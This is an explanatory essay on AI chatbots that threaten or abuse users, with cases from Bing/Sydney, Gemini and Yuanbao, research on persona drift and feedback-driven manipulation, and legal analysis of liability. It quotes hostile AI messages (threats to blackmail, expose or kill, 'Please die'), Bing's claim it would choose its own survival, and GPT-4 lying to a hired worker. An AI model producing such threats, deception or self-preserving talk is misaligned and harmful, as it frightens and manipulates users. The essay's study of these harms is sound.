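# When an AI system threatens or intimidates a person: harm, liability and remedy

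## What an AI threat is when no one intends it

Chatbots and other systems built on large language models, which generate text a word or word-fragment at a time, sometimes produce messages that read as threats. In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine replied to Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published its hidden instructions, "My rules are more important than not harming you". That month it also displayed a threat to the philosopher Seth Lazar, then deleted it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes both messages in its entry *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users*, where an automatic classifier has marked the intent as "Unintentional". Nobody at Microsoft wrote these messages or wanted anyone to receive them. This poses a problem for both philosophy and law, because a threat is ordinarily something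 one person does to another on purpose.

### The ordinary account of a threat

A person who threatens someone announces a harm that they control, or seem to control, in order to frighten the other person or change what they do. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most influential analysis of how this works in a 1969 essay on coercion. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a person P coerces a person Q when six conditions hold:

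1. P wants to stop Q from doing some act A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with something that leaves Q worse off for having done it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make P's response less likely.

When a language model takes P's place, the text that reaches Q can still describe a harm and make it conditional on something Q might do. The messages to von Hagen, for example, included a request not to "hack" the chatbot again. But the first condition may not be met, because there may be nothing behind the words that wants anything. The model usually also lacks the power to carry out the harm, since a program confined to a chat window can do little to its reader. This lack of power matters less than it seems, because a robber with a toy pistol still makes a threat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy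 likewise counts a bluff as an instance of the coercer's technique.

The last three conditions concern only the recipient, so they are the same when the sender is a machine. Someone who reads such a message may believe it, lose sleep over it, call the police or take down a post. If they act to avert the announced harm, they act for the same kind of reason as they would if a human blackmailer had sent the message.

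Philosophers disagree about whether the first condition fails. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) summarises one side of the debate, on which some writers deny that language models perform speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as promising or threatening) and others allow them assertions at most. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) offers a partial counterexample from the safety testing of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers gave the model access to a site for hiring freelancers, and a worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model, prompted to write out its reasoning, generated a note about making up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. That looks like a plan to make a listener believe something false, though it is a single anecdote about a system that outsiders could not examine. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) leaves open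 whether models can intend anything, since the answer depends on whether intending requires consciousness, goals of one's own or something else that models may lack.

An account of the harm does not need to settle this. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) locates the meaning of generated text in "human hearer uptake", or what the reader takes the words to do. Similarly, *threatening output* means text or speech from an AI system that a reasonable recipient could take as a threat, intimidation or coercion, whatever produced it. The word "reasonable" excludes far-fetched readings of harmless text, but a menacing message still counts even if a particular reader did not take it seriously.

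### Four kinds of threatening output

Threatening output comes in four kinds, and a single message can belong to more than one of them.

- A *direct threat* announces that the system will itself harm the person, for instance by exposing a secret or deleting their files.
- An *abusive message* insults or degrades the person, or wishes them dead, without announcing any act.
- A *false warning* tells the person, untruly, that other people are about to harm them.
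- *Coercive pressure* uses guilt, fear or a refusal to let go in order to make the person do something, as when a chatbot answers every goodbye with reproaches until the user stays.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) includes an "agent-of-harm test" to help an automatic grader of model replies distinguish threats from warnings. The test depends on who would deliver the harm and whose interest the statement serves. Advice to back up one's notes before deleting an app is a warning, however stern, because the deletion would cause the loss and the advice helps the user. A remark that files have a way of vanishing when people delete their assistant is a veiled threat because it uses the loss as leverage. Under this rubric, insults without menace and firm refusals to continue a conversation are not threats.

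By the same test, a chatbot that falsely tells a user that killers are coming to their house has not threatened anyone, because the harm would come from third parties and the message is presented as help. But a user who believes the message may well find it more frightening than a direct threat, because a chatbot could not physically attack them as killers could. A user who acts on it may also endanger bystanders. A scheme limited to threats in the narrow sense would not cover such messages.

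"Coercive pressure" is also broader than what philosophers call coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation, and Kiener, in *Coercion*, restricts the word to force or threats. By these definitions, much of what a clingy chatbot says would be manipulation rather than coercion. The broader term is useful because companion chatbots, which companies build to act as a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations, can influence what a user does without stating a penalty.

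*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 35,390 Reddit posts and conversation excerpts from users of the companion chatbot Replika. It found harmful behaviour in 10,371 of them (29 percent), in six categories that include harassment, verbal abuse and relational transgression. People post the exchanges that struck them, so this share is not an estimate of how often Replika behaves harmfully in daily use. The paper also distinguishes four roles for the chatbot (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler), based on how far it started the harmful exchange and how far it took part. These roles matter because a chatbot that becomes hostile unprompted raises a different question of responsibility from one that goes along with a user's harmful suggestion.

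### How a model comes to produce hostile text

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a vast body of human writing. That writing contains ransom notes, villains' speeches and forum abuse, and a model that can predict such text can also generate it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the result as a system that can simulate many characters, or personas. In a later phase, called post-training, developers steer the model towards one of them, the helpful "Assistant".

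That much is established, but the stronger claim, that the finished product behaves as it does largely because of this one character's traits, is a hypothesis. Marks and colleagues, who study it at the AI company Anthropic, are unsure how complete it is. Their evidence includes models' use of emotional language that no known part of their training rewards. When the researchers began the reasoning of the company's Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about rogue AI. A chatbot that menaces a hostile user may similarly be continuing a familiar story about menacing machines, though this is a guess for any particular incident.

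Instructions from a user, or from an operator (the person or business that sets up a system on another company's model), can pull a model away from its default Assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available models with prompts that assigned a persona likely to go along with harmful requests. Between 65 and 89 percent of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the researchers asked similar questions without the persona. The roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The effect of persona instructions is well established for these models, but the harmful answers were things like advice on ransomware, and the researchers were not testing for threats against the user.

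A model can drift from its assigned personality without being instructed to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model talking to a copy of itself moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds. To measure drift inside a model, Lu and colleagues identified a direction in its internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like it currently is. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another AI model playing the user. All three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, a model ended up encouraging the suicidal thoughts of a simulated user in distress.

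Length alone does not explain this. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, so a model's position depends more on what it has just received than on where it was before. In a long emotional conversation, however, one emotional message follows another. When the researchers kept the models' internal activity within its usual range, harmful answers to persona prompts fell by nearly 60 percent with no loss on tests of ability. This is good evidence that position on the scale helps to cause the behaviour, but it comes from simulated users and mid-sized models, and commercial chatbots may behave differently. Microsoft confirmed in 2023 that its Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database.

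Training that rewards approval is another route. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company began to withdraw within days. The update had made the model too eager to please, to the point of "fueling anger" and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had held flattery in check. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced a more extreme version in the laboratory, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded encouragement of violence or drug use. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else, even when only 2 percent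 of users were susceptible. Standard tests for toxic language often showed no deterioration.

These findings explain harmful encouragement better than they explain threats, because few people give positive feedback when they are threatened. A system rewarded for keeping people in conversation could plausibly learn to make them feel guilty about leaving, since guilt makes them stay longer. But Williams and colleagues rewarded approval rather than time spent, so their experiment does not show that this happens.

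Training examples that contain no hostility can still make a model hostile. Ye and colleagues searched automatically for small sets of questions and answers with unexpected side effects, and found hundreds that made small models more likely to threaten users. Many of these sets looked like ordinary training material, although the resulting rates of threats were often modest. A company could therefore introduce the problem without anyone noticing it in the data. None of these studies traces a threat that a real user received to its cause, and outsiders who want to find the cause depend largely on the company's records.

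### The legal terms

Because no person wrote the message, someone harmed by it usually has to bring a claim against a company, either the operator or the provider that develops the model or offers the chatbot.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A supermarket that leaves spilled oil on the floor for an hour is negligent when a customer slips on it.

*Strict product liability* is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. If a lemonade bottle explodes in a buyer's hand because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer must pay for the injury even if its inspections were excellent.

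A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. If a heater sets fire to curtains whenever it tips over because it lacks a cheap cut-off switch, every heater of that model has the defect. American courts often weigh the risks of a design against its usefulness. This means judging whether the design was reasonable, so strict liability for design defects is closer to negligence than its name suggests.

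*Failure to warn* means not telling users about a danger the maker knew or should have known about, such as selling a cold remedy that causes sleepiness with no warning to drivers on the box. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a warning does not excuse a careless design.

*Stand-alone emotional harm* is distress or psychological injury without physical injury or property damage. An example is a pedestrian who cannot sleep after a falling beam misses them by a metre. Common-law courts have traditionally compensated such harm more reluctantly than physical injury. This is a serious obstacle to claims over threatening AI output, because the first harm it causes is the distress of reading it.

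*Consumer-protection law* forbids businesses to treat customers unfairly or deceptively. A dealer breaks this law by selling a flood-damaged car as undamaged, and a company might break it by advertising a chatbot as safe for children while knowing that it is not. Public authorities can often enforce the law without waiting for an injured buyer to sue.

### Why criminal law asks about the mind and product law about the product

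Criminal punishment expresses blame, and blame depends on what a person knew or meant. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant had some understanding that his messages were threatening. This requirement also protects lawful speech, Justice Elena Kagan explained, because people unsure where the legal line falls would otherwise censor themselves.

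Ayres and Balkin, two law professors at Yale, argue that this reason does not apply to AI programs, which have no political liberty to protect and do not fall silent for fear of prosecution. They also don't think the public's interest in receiving information changes this, since the law does not excuse a person who knowingly defames a public figure just because an audience wanted to listen. They want the law to presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, and to hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards of care. Otherwise a company could escape a rule about intent just by using a program to speak for it.

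Their argument is stronger for the program than for the company, because a company that fears damages might make its chatbot refuse crime fiction or frank talk about violence. That is a reason to hold the company liable only when its safeguards were unreasonable, not for every frightening sentence. Ayres and Balkin favour negligence for defamatory output, partly because it leaves room for useful innovation. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to use the idea of machine intention. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without granting the system legal personhood.

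Product law can reach a result without any such theory because it does not depend on the product's intent. A court asks whether the heater was safe enough, what a safer one would have cost and who sold it. For a chatbot, the question of who sold it can be the hardest, because one company may train the underlying model, a second may adapt it and a third may offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin compare these companies to the makers of parts in a finished product, each with a duty that depends on its role.

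## Bing Chat's threats in 2023 and the law of threats

### The messages to von Hagen and Lazar

Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. The chatbot ran on OpenAI technology and could search the web before answering. Von Hagen, then 23, got it to reveal its codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules, and he posted a screenshot on Twitter. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It correctly listed some public details, then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

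Futurism reports that von Hagen also asked whether his survival mattered more than the chatbot's. The chatbot replied that if it had to choose, "I would probably choose my own", and threatened to call the authorities if he tried to hack it again. *Bing Unbound*, DeepLearning.AI's roundup of the chatbot's behaviour, quotes a harsher message to a user who had tweeted about the trick, a description that fits von Hagen: "I can even expose your personal information and reputation to the public".

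The chatbot told Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and claimed it could expose and ruin him. He posted a screen recording that shows the message disappearing. Lazar (2023) also posted a second exchange, in which the chatbot threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. Neither his captions nor Time's article gives the questions that led to these messages, so it is hard to judge how far he provoked them. He seems to have been more fascinated than afraid. His notes, *Ethics for Generative Agents*, mention the death threat and an invitation to join a kidnapping plot, but also call the chatbot "vastly more engaging" than ordinary ChatGPT. He worried that companies or governments could use such systems to manipulate people on a large scale.

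An automatic filter probably deleted the message. A reporter for Tom's Hardware saw the app erase several provocative replies before they had finished appearing, and concluded that some function was checking the chatbot's output for references to harm. If so, the filter acted too late to keep Lazar from seeing the threat, and it removed the evidence from his screen. Without a recording, he would have had little to show anyone who doubted him.

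The chatbot could probably do almost none of what it threatened. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post from that month, mentions sending email only as a feature that users had requested. The chatbot could find von Hagen's tweets and repeat them to him, but it had no evident way to contact the police or publish anything. It gave no evidence for its claim to a journalist that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams. Von Hagen understood these limits and told Time that he did not feel personally at risk. Someone who knew less about the product might have found the threats more credible, because the chatbot could look people up online.

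### A complaint from India before the launch

Microsoft had been testing an earlier version of Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that Gupta then warned that the behaviour might be reported, and the chatbot replied that nobody would listen: "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble what Roose and others saw later. The forum has since closed, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

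The complaint matters legally because it bears on *notice*, meaning earlier events or test results that showed a company a harm was likely. Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the chatbot was and asked whether the post was about Bing. After the launch, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin tweeted that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases, Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*.

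This is weak evidence that anyone in charge knew of the problem, but better evidence that Microsoft should have known, since the company was running the test partly to collect feedback and the complaint was on its own website. But Gupta had reported an abusive message rather than a direct threat, and it came from an older model. Gupta had also provoked the chatbot by swearing at it and threatening it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The post therefore gave notice that the system could turn hostile towards an angry user, but not that it would threaten to expose someone.

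Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for overlooking the industry's record. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew another chatbot, Tay, less than a day after it began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the new technology before release.

### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on conversations

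In its post, Microsoft attributed the hostile replies to chat sessions of 15 or more questions. It said the likely causes were that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the user's messages. The company added that this took "a lot of prompting" and that most people would not run into it.

This does not obviously explain what happened to von Hagen. In Time's account, the first hostile reply came after he simply asked what the chatbot knew about him, and the article does not mention a long session beforehand. The chatbot had found his tweets, and reading about its own "hacking" may have steered it towards hostility. That is a guess, but it fits what Lu and colleagues later found in other models, where the content of the latest message explained much of the drift away from the usual Assistant persona.

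On 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. The company said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many users still asked for longer chats. Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and planned to raise the daily limit to 100. It also added a turn counter and a setting for the chatbot's tone. By 1 June, the limits had reached 30 turns per session and 300 per day (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

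The new session limit was twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. A limit that long would be reasonable if the company had since improved the model, but none of these announcements includes figures on how often hostile replies still occurred.

Microsoft also said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long conversations, so it needed public testers. This explanation has some merit, since company testers may not argue with a chatbot for two hours. But the trial in India had already given ordinary users an earlier version, and at least one of them had reported the problem.

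### Four legal claims that depend on a state of mind

Four legal claims might seem to fit messages like these. The elements vary between American states, but the usual versions are as follows.

| Claim | What happened | The speaker's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal threat | A serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence | At least recklessness about whether others will take it as a threat of violence |
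| Extortion | A threat, for example to injure someone or reveal a secret, used to obtain money or some other advantage | Intent to obtain the advantage through the threat |
| Civil assault | Conduct that makes someone reasonably expect immediate harmful or offensive physical contact | Intent to make the contact or to cause that expectation |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct that causes severe emotional distress | Intent to cause such distress, or recklessness about causing it |

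The mental element for criminal threats comes from *Counterman v. Colorado*. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, whom the court called C. W. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept writing from new accounts. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She slept badly, stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The Colorado courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury convicted him.

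The Supreme Court vacated the judgment because the state had not shown that Counterman was aware of how threatening his messages were. The majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, requires prosecutors to prove at least *recklessness*, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk that others will take the words as threatening violence. They do not have to prove that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* says that a reckless speaker is aware that others could read the statement as a threat. Carelessness is not enough, because a careless speaker may never have thought about the risk.

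The majority also held that a statement can be a threat "based solely on its objective content". On that view, the chatbot's message about killing Lazar could count as a threat, but there is no speaker with a guilty mind. In her concurrence, Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed with this order of analysis and treated threatening someone as an intentional act, which would suggest that text with no intention behind it is not a "true threat". The result for the chatbot is the same on either view, since a court has no accepted way to find that a language model was aware of a risk and ignored it.

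Most of the other Bing messages would not qualify as criminal threats even if a person had written them, because a threat to expose someone's secrets is not a threat of violence. Extortion fits them better, but it requires the speaker to use the threat to obtain something. The quoted message to Lazar contains no demand. The chatbot did ask von Hagen to stop hacking it, but many extortion laws cover only demands for money or property, and separate offences cover forcing someone to act or not to act. All of these offences also require a purpose, which is even harder to attribute to a language model than awareness of a risk.

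A civil assault claim fails too, because the victim must expect physical contact almost at once and a chatbot on a screen cannot touch anyone. Courts also traditionally require some act or circumstance beyond the words themselves, such as a raised fist. A person who typed the same messages from another country would not have committed assault either.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress is the closest legal fit because it covers psychological harm directly and does not require a threat of violence. But the conduct must be "extreme and outrageous", a standard that courts apply strictly and ordinary insults don't meet, and the distress must be severe. C. W.'s anxiety, lost sleep and cancelled performances would help a claimant show severe distress, whereas von Hagen and Lazar described nothing similar in their published accounts.

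A reader who did suffer severe distress would still have to show that the defendant had the required state of mind. For the company, the outrageous conduct would have to be something like releasing a chatbot despite knowing that it was likely to cause severe distress. Some states, including California, also require that the defendant directed the conduct at the claimant or knew that the claimant was present. A company that offers one chatbot to the public usually meets neither condition.

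### Judging the company instead

The main reply is that courts should examine what the company did. One version keeps the recklessness standard and applies it to people at the company. Prosecutors or claimants would have to show that someone there knew the chatbot might threaten users and released it anyway. The filter that apparently deleted Lazar's message suggests that Microsoft foresaw harmful output in general. But the filter was also a precaution, which makes it harder to argue that the company ignored the risk. Knowledge may also be spread across a company. A support worker might read a complaint without understanding it, while the executive who approves the launch never sees it.

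Ayres and Balkin would make liability easier to establish by applying their objective standard of care. Where the law would require proof that a human being acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would ask whether those who design, maintain and use the program took reasonable care.

One argument for holding companies liable for their programs is based on the law of agency, which governs when one person is responsible for what another does on their behalf. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful acts at work, and also for failing to train or supervise the employee. By analogy, a company could be liable for what its program does, for training it badly, or for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks. Microsoft offered Bing Chat to the public and OpenAI supplied the underlying technology, so a court might have to examine the conduct of both.

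In their discussion of defamation, Ayres and Balkin expect designers to choose training data carefully, filter out harmful material, test thoroughly and keep updating the system as new problems appear. Applying this standard to threats would raise the questions of whether Microsoft could have checked each reply before displaying it and whether someone should have read the complaints from India. Ayres and Balkin also hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse. Many people will obviously try to provoke a new chatbot, so it would not be a complete defence that users had done so.

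The limit on turns would be useful evidence of a safer design, since Microsoft introduced it within two weeks of the launch. American rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using a later fix to prove earlier carelessness, but usually allow it as proof that the fix was feasible if the company disputes this. Microsoft could reply that users found short chats less useful. A court would then have to weigh that loss of usefulness against the number and seriousness of hostile replies. Microsoft gave no count of these in its posts beyond "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model.

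Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions goes further than the legal authority they cite. The passage they quote from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, covers someone who *knows* that a consequence is certain or substantially certain. Microsoft could foresee that its chatbot would sometimes be hostile without knowing that it would threaten Lazar. Treating every foreseeable threat as intended would remove much of the difference between deliberate harm and a known risk of an otherwise useful product. Their objective standard avoids this problem and is the better part of their proposal.

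The objective standard also faces a constitutional objection, because the defendant would be a company, and companies have speech rights even if programs do not. A civil claim would not necessarily avoid this objection, because the *Counterman* majority noted that some of the Court's mental-state requirements, such as those for incitement, also apply in civil cases. Courts might avoid it by treating the claim as one about the product's design rather than its speech. That is more plausible when the claim concerns a missing or inadequate safeguard, such as a filter that works too slowly, than when it concerns a particular sentence.

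A finding of carelessness may also do little for the victim, because it does not express the same blame as a conviction for threatening someone, and a civil claim for carelessness may fail if the only harm is distress. Carelessness can be hard to prove, too. Ayres and Balkin mention a lawsuit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that a Georgia judge later ruled against Walters and found no negligence by OpenAI.

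Some scholars question whether AI programs lack intentions. Gervais and Nay cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they would let the law attribute such conduct to developers, users or others. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability in systems that lack legal personhood. These ideas may suit agents that plan over many steps, but they would add little in the Bing case, where the evidence is a few hostile replies and the more useful questions are about testing and safeguards.

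### A chatbot's promise to pay

A Chinese court has ruled on the closely related question of whether a company is bound by a promise its chatbot made. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the country's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", gives the facts. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it information from the university's website, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

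The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025, although the ruling became widely known in January 2026.

The court held that the promise did not bind the company, for four reasons. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot express a legally binding intention or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an intention of its own. Under social and commercial custom, it was not yet reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. The company had also never indicated that it would be bound by the chatbot's output.

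Liang also argued that the false information had harmed him. The court classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific use for which its quality can be inspected, that its text is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot fully predict or control that text. It added that strict liability might hold back the industry. The company had displayed clear warnings and used standard methods to improve accuracy, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on retrieved documents when it answers. The court found no fault, and no proof that Liang had suffered a loss or that the error had affected his application.

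The same reasoning suggests that a chatbot's threat is not legally a threat by the company. If the chatbot cannot express the company's intention to pay someone, it presumably cannot express the company's intention to harm them either. But a promise has value only if someone can hold the company to it, whereas a threat can frighten a person who knows the company never approved it. A notice that AI makes mistakes may warn users against relying on a false campus address, but it is much less help to someone reading a death threat.

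The standard of care could also be stricter for threats than for inaccurate answers. The court required reasonable efforts to make answers accurate, but imposed a strict duty to screen out toxic, harmful and illegal content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads this as a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates prohibited content. On his reading, a user who received an unlawful threat would not have to show that the company's safeguards were inadequate. The user would still have to prove harm and causation, and a court would have to decide whether the message was prohibited, which seems more likely for a threat of violence than for a rude remark.

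The analysis by King & Wood Mallesons adds that the court expected more from services in sensitive areas, including psychological counselling and emotional companionship. It leaves open what a provider would owe if a chatbot's output caused mental harm or death. The ruling is also one court's decision about an inaccurate answer, and courts elsewhere may give warnings less weight. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI-generated search summaries falsely called two publishers scams. Google argued that its notice telling users to double-check responses protected it, but the court held it liable. Google plans to appeal.

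## Single abusive messages from Gemini and Yuanbao

### A homework conversation that ended with "Please die"

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was asking Google's chatbot Gemini for help with homework on ageing and elder care, whereas von Hagen and Lazar had been exploring what a new chatbot would do. His sister Sumedha was sitting next to him. After about twenty prompts, Gemini produced a reply unrelated to his question. It began "This is for you, human", called him "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and ended "Please die. Please."

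The message was abusive rather than directly threatening, because it wished Reddy dead without saying that anyone would harm him, although news reports called it a threat. "It definitely scared me, for more than a day", he said in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. His sister said she had not felt such panic in a long time and had wanted to throw all her devices out of the window. CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI* quotes Reddy describing a racing heart, trouble sleeping over the following days and what he called "a sort of post-traumatic stress". Both siblings worried about what the message might have done to someone who was alone and already thinking about self-harm.

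Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this message had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is a poor description, because the message was fluent and addressed its reader directly, which is why it was frightening. In a longer statement, quoted in Information Age's *Please die Google's AI abuses grad student*, Google called the message an isolated incident and said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation while it investigated.

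### Did Reddy provoke it?

Some people online suspected that Reddy had tricked the model. Al-Sibai, in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*, reports theories that Reddy had either set up a "Gem", a custom persona for Gemini, to behave badly, or inserted a triggering message and then hidden it. Reddy denied having done anything to cause the reply.

His sister posted a link to the whole conversation, and the transcript, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), mostly supports his account. He asks the chatbot to rewrite paragraphs, add detail and answer quiz questions. Some prompts are curt, but none is hostile or asks for abuse or role-play. The last prompt contains two true-or-false questions, one about children who live with grandparents and one about older people's social networks. Several blank lines and the stray word "Listen" separate them. The word is more likely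 the label of an audio button, copied from the quiz page, than the sign of tampering some readers took it for, since the prompt also includes "Question 16 (1 point)".

A post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die*, accuses the user of cheating on an online test and calls the reply appropriate. The question numbers and points suggest a graded quiz, but they don't show whether its rules allowed outside help. Cheating would not be manipulation of the model, and it would hardly justify telling him to die.

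A transcript shows only visible text, so a hidden instruction remains possible. Google was in a better position to check, but it could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the message, according to FOX Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'*. The company found no systemic problem and did not accuse Reddy of making such an attempt.

There is also some evidence that the message was less random than "isolated" suggests. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self harm* collects posts from X by people who continued the conversation. When one of them replied "But I don't want to", Gemini generated drafts again urging the user to die. Another user wrote that such replies appeared "pretty often" when a prompt ended with an extra space. These reports are second-hand, and further replies in the same conversation are not independent incidents.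 But if the reports are accurate, something in that conversation made abusive replies fairly likely, at least for a while.

### The missing explanation

Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reported that Google was working to identify the root cause. The company does not appear to have published a *root-cause account*, which is a company's explanation of what technically produced a harmful output. Calling the message "non-sensical" or "isolated" does not explain what produced it.

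Outsiders have guessed at why Gemini produced the message. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at the Australian Catholic University, suggested to Information Age that the model had continued the conversation's negative theme instead of answering. *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposes either that the model was giving an example of verbal abuse, a subject of the quiz, or that a long run of repetitive demands resembled a science-fiction plot in which an AI finally snaps.

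One detail in the transcript fits the science-fiction theory. Reddy pasted in a passage that seems to have come from a chatbot, since its narrator says "I cannot personally feel emotions" and speculates about human behaviour. The model had therefore processed text in a machine's voice before it generated a speech addressed to a "human". This is consistent with Marks and colleagues' account of models that simulate characters, but nobody outside Google can test it.

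Google gave a little more explanation for a later fault. In August 2025, after Gemini had repeatedly called itself a fool and a failure, the product lead Logan Kilpatrick attributed this to "an annoying infinite looping bug", according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*. This is only a label, but engineers elsewhere can at least use it to work out what sort of fault to look for.

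### Yuanbao's insults in January and February 2026

Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, has tens of millions of daily users, many of whom reach it through the messaging app WeChat. In early January 2026, a user with the handle Jianghan posted screenshots and a recording on the social network RedNote. He had asked Yuanbao to debug and change some code. According to The Star's *It's HAL out there*, Yuanbao insulted him twice within two hours, with replies including "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" In *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, Li (2026) translates a longer reply in which Yuanbao called him annoying and accused him of wasting other people's time every day.

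Tencent answered the next day in the comments under his post. It apologised and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". In Li's translation, the company said it had checked its logs and confirmed that the user had done nothing wrong to trigger the reply. It also denied that an employee had written the reply, as some people online suspected. This was a better response than Google's because Tencent apologised and publicly cleared the user while strangers were still arguing about whether he was to blame. But logs of this kind record what a user typed and what the system returned, and don't show why the model returned it. An industry analyst quoted by Li speculated that the model had learned the language from programmers' notes in its training data.

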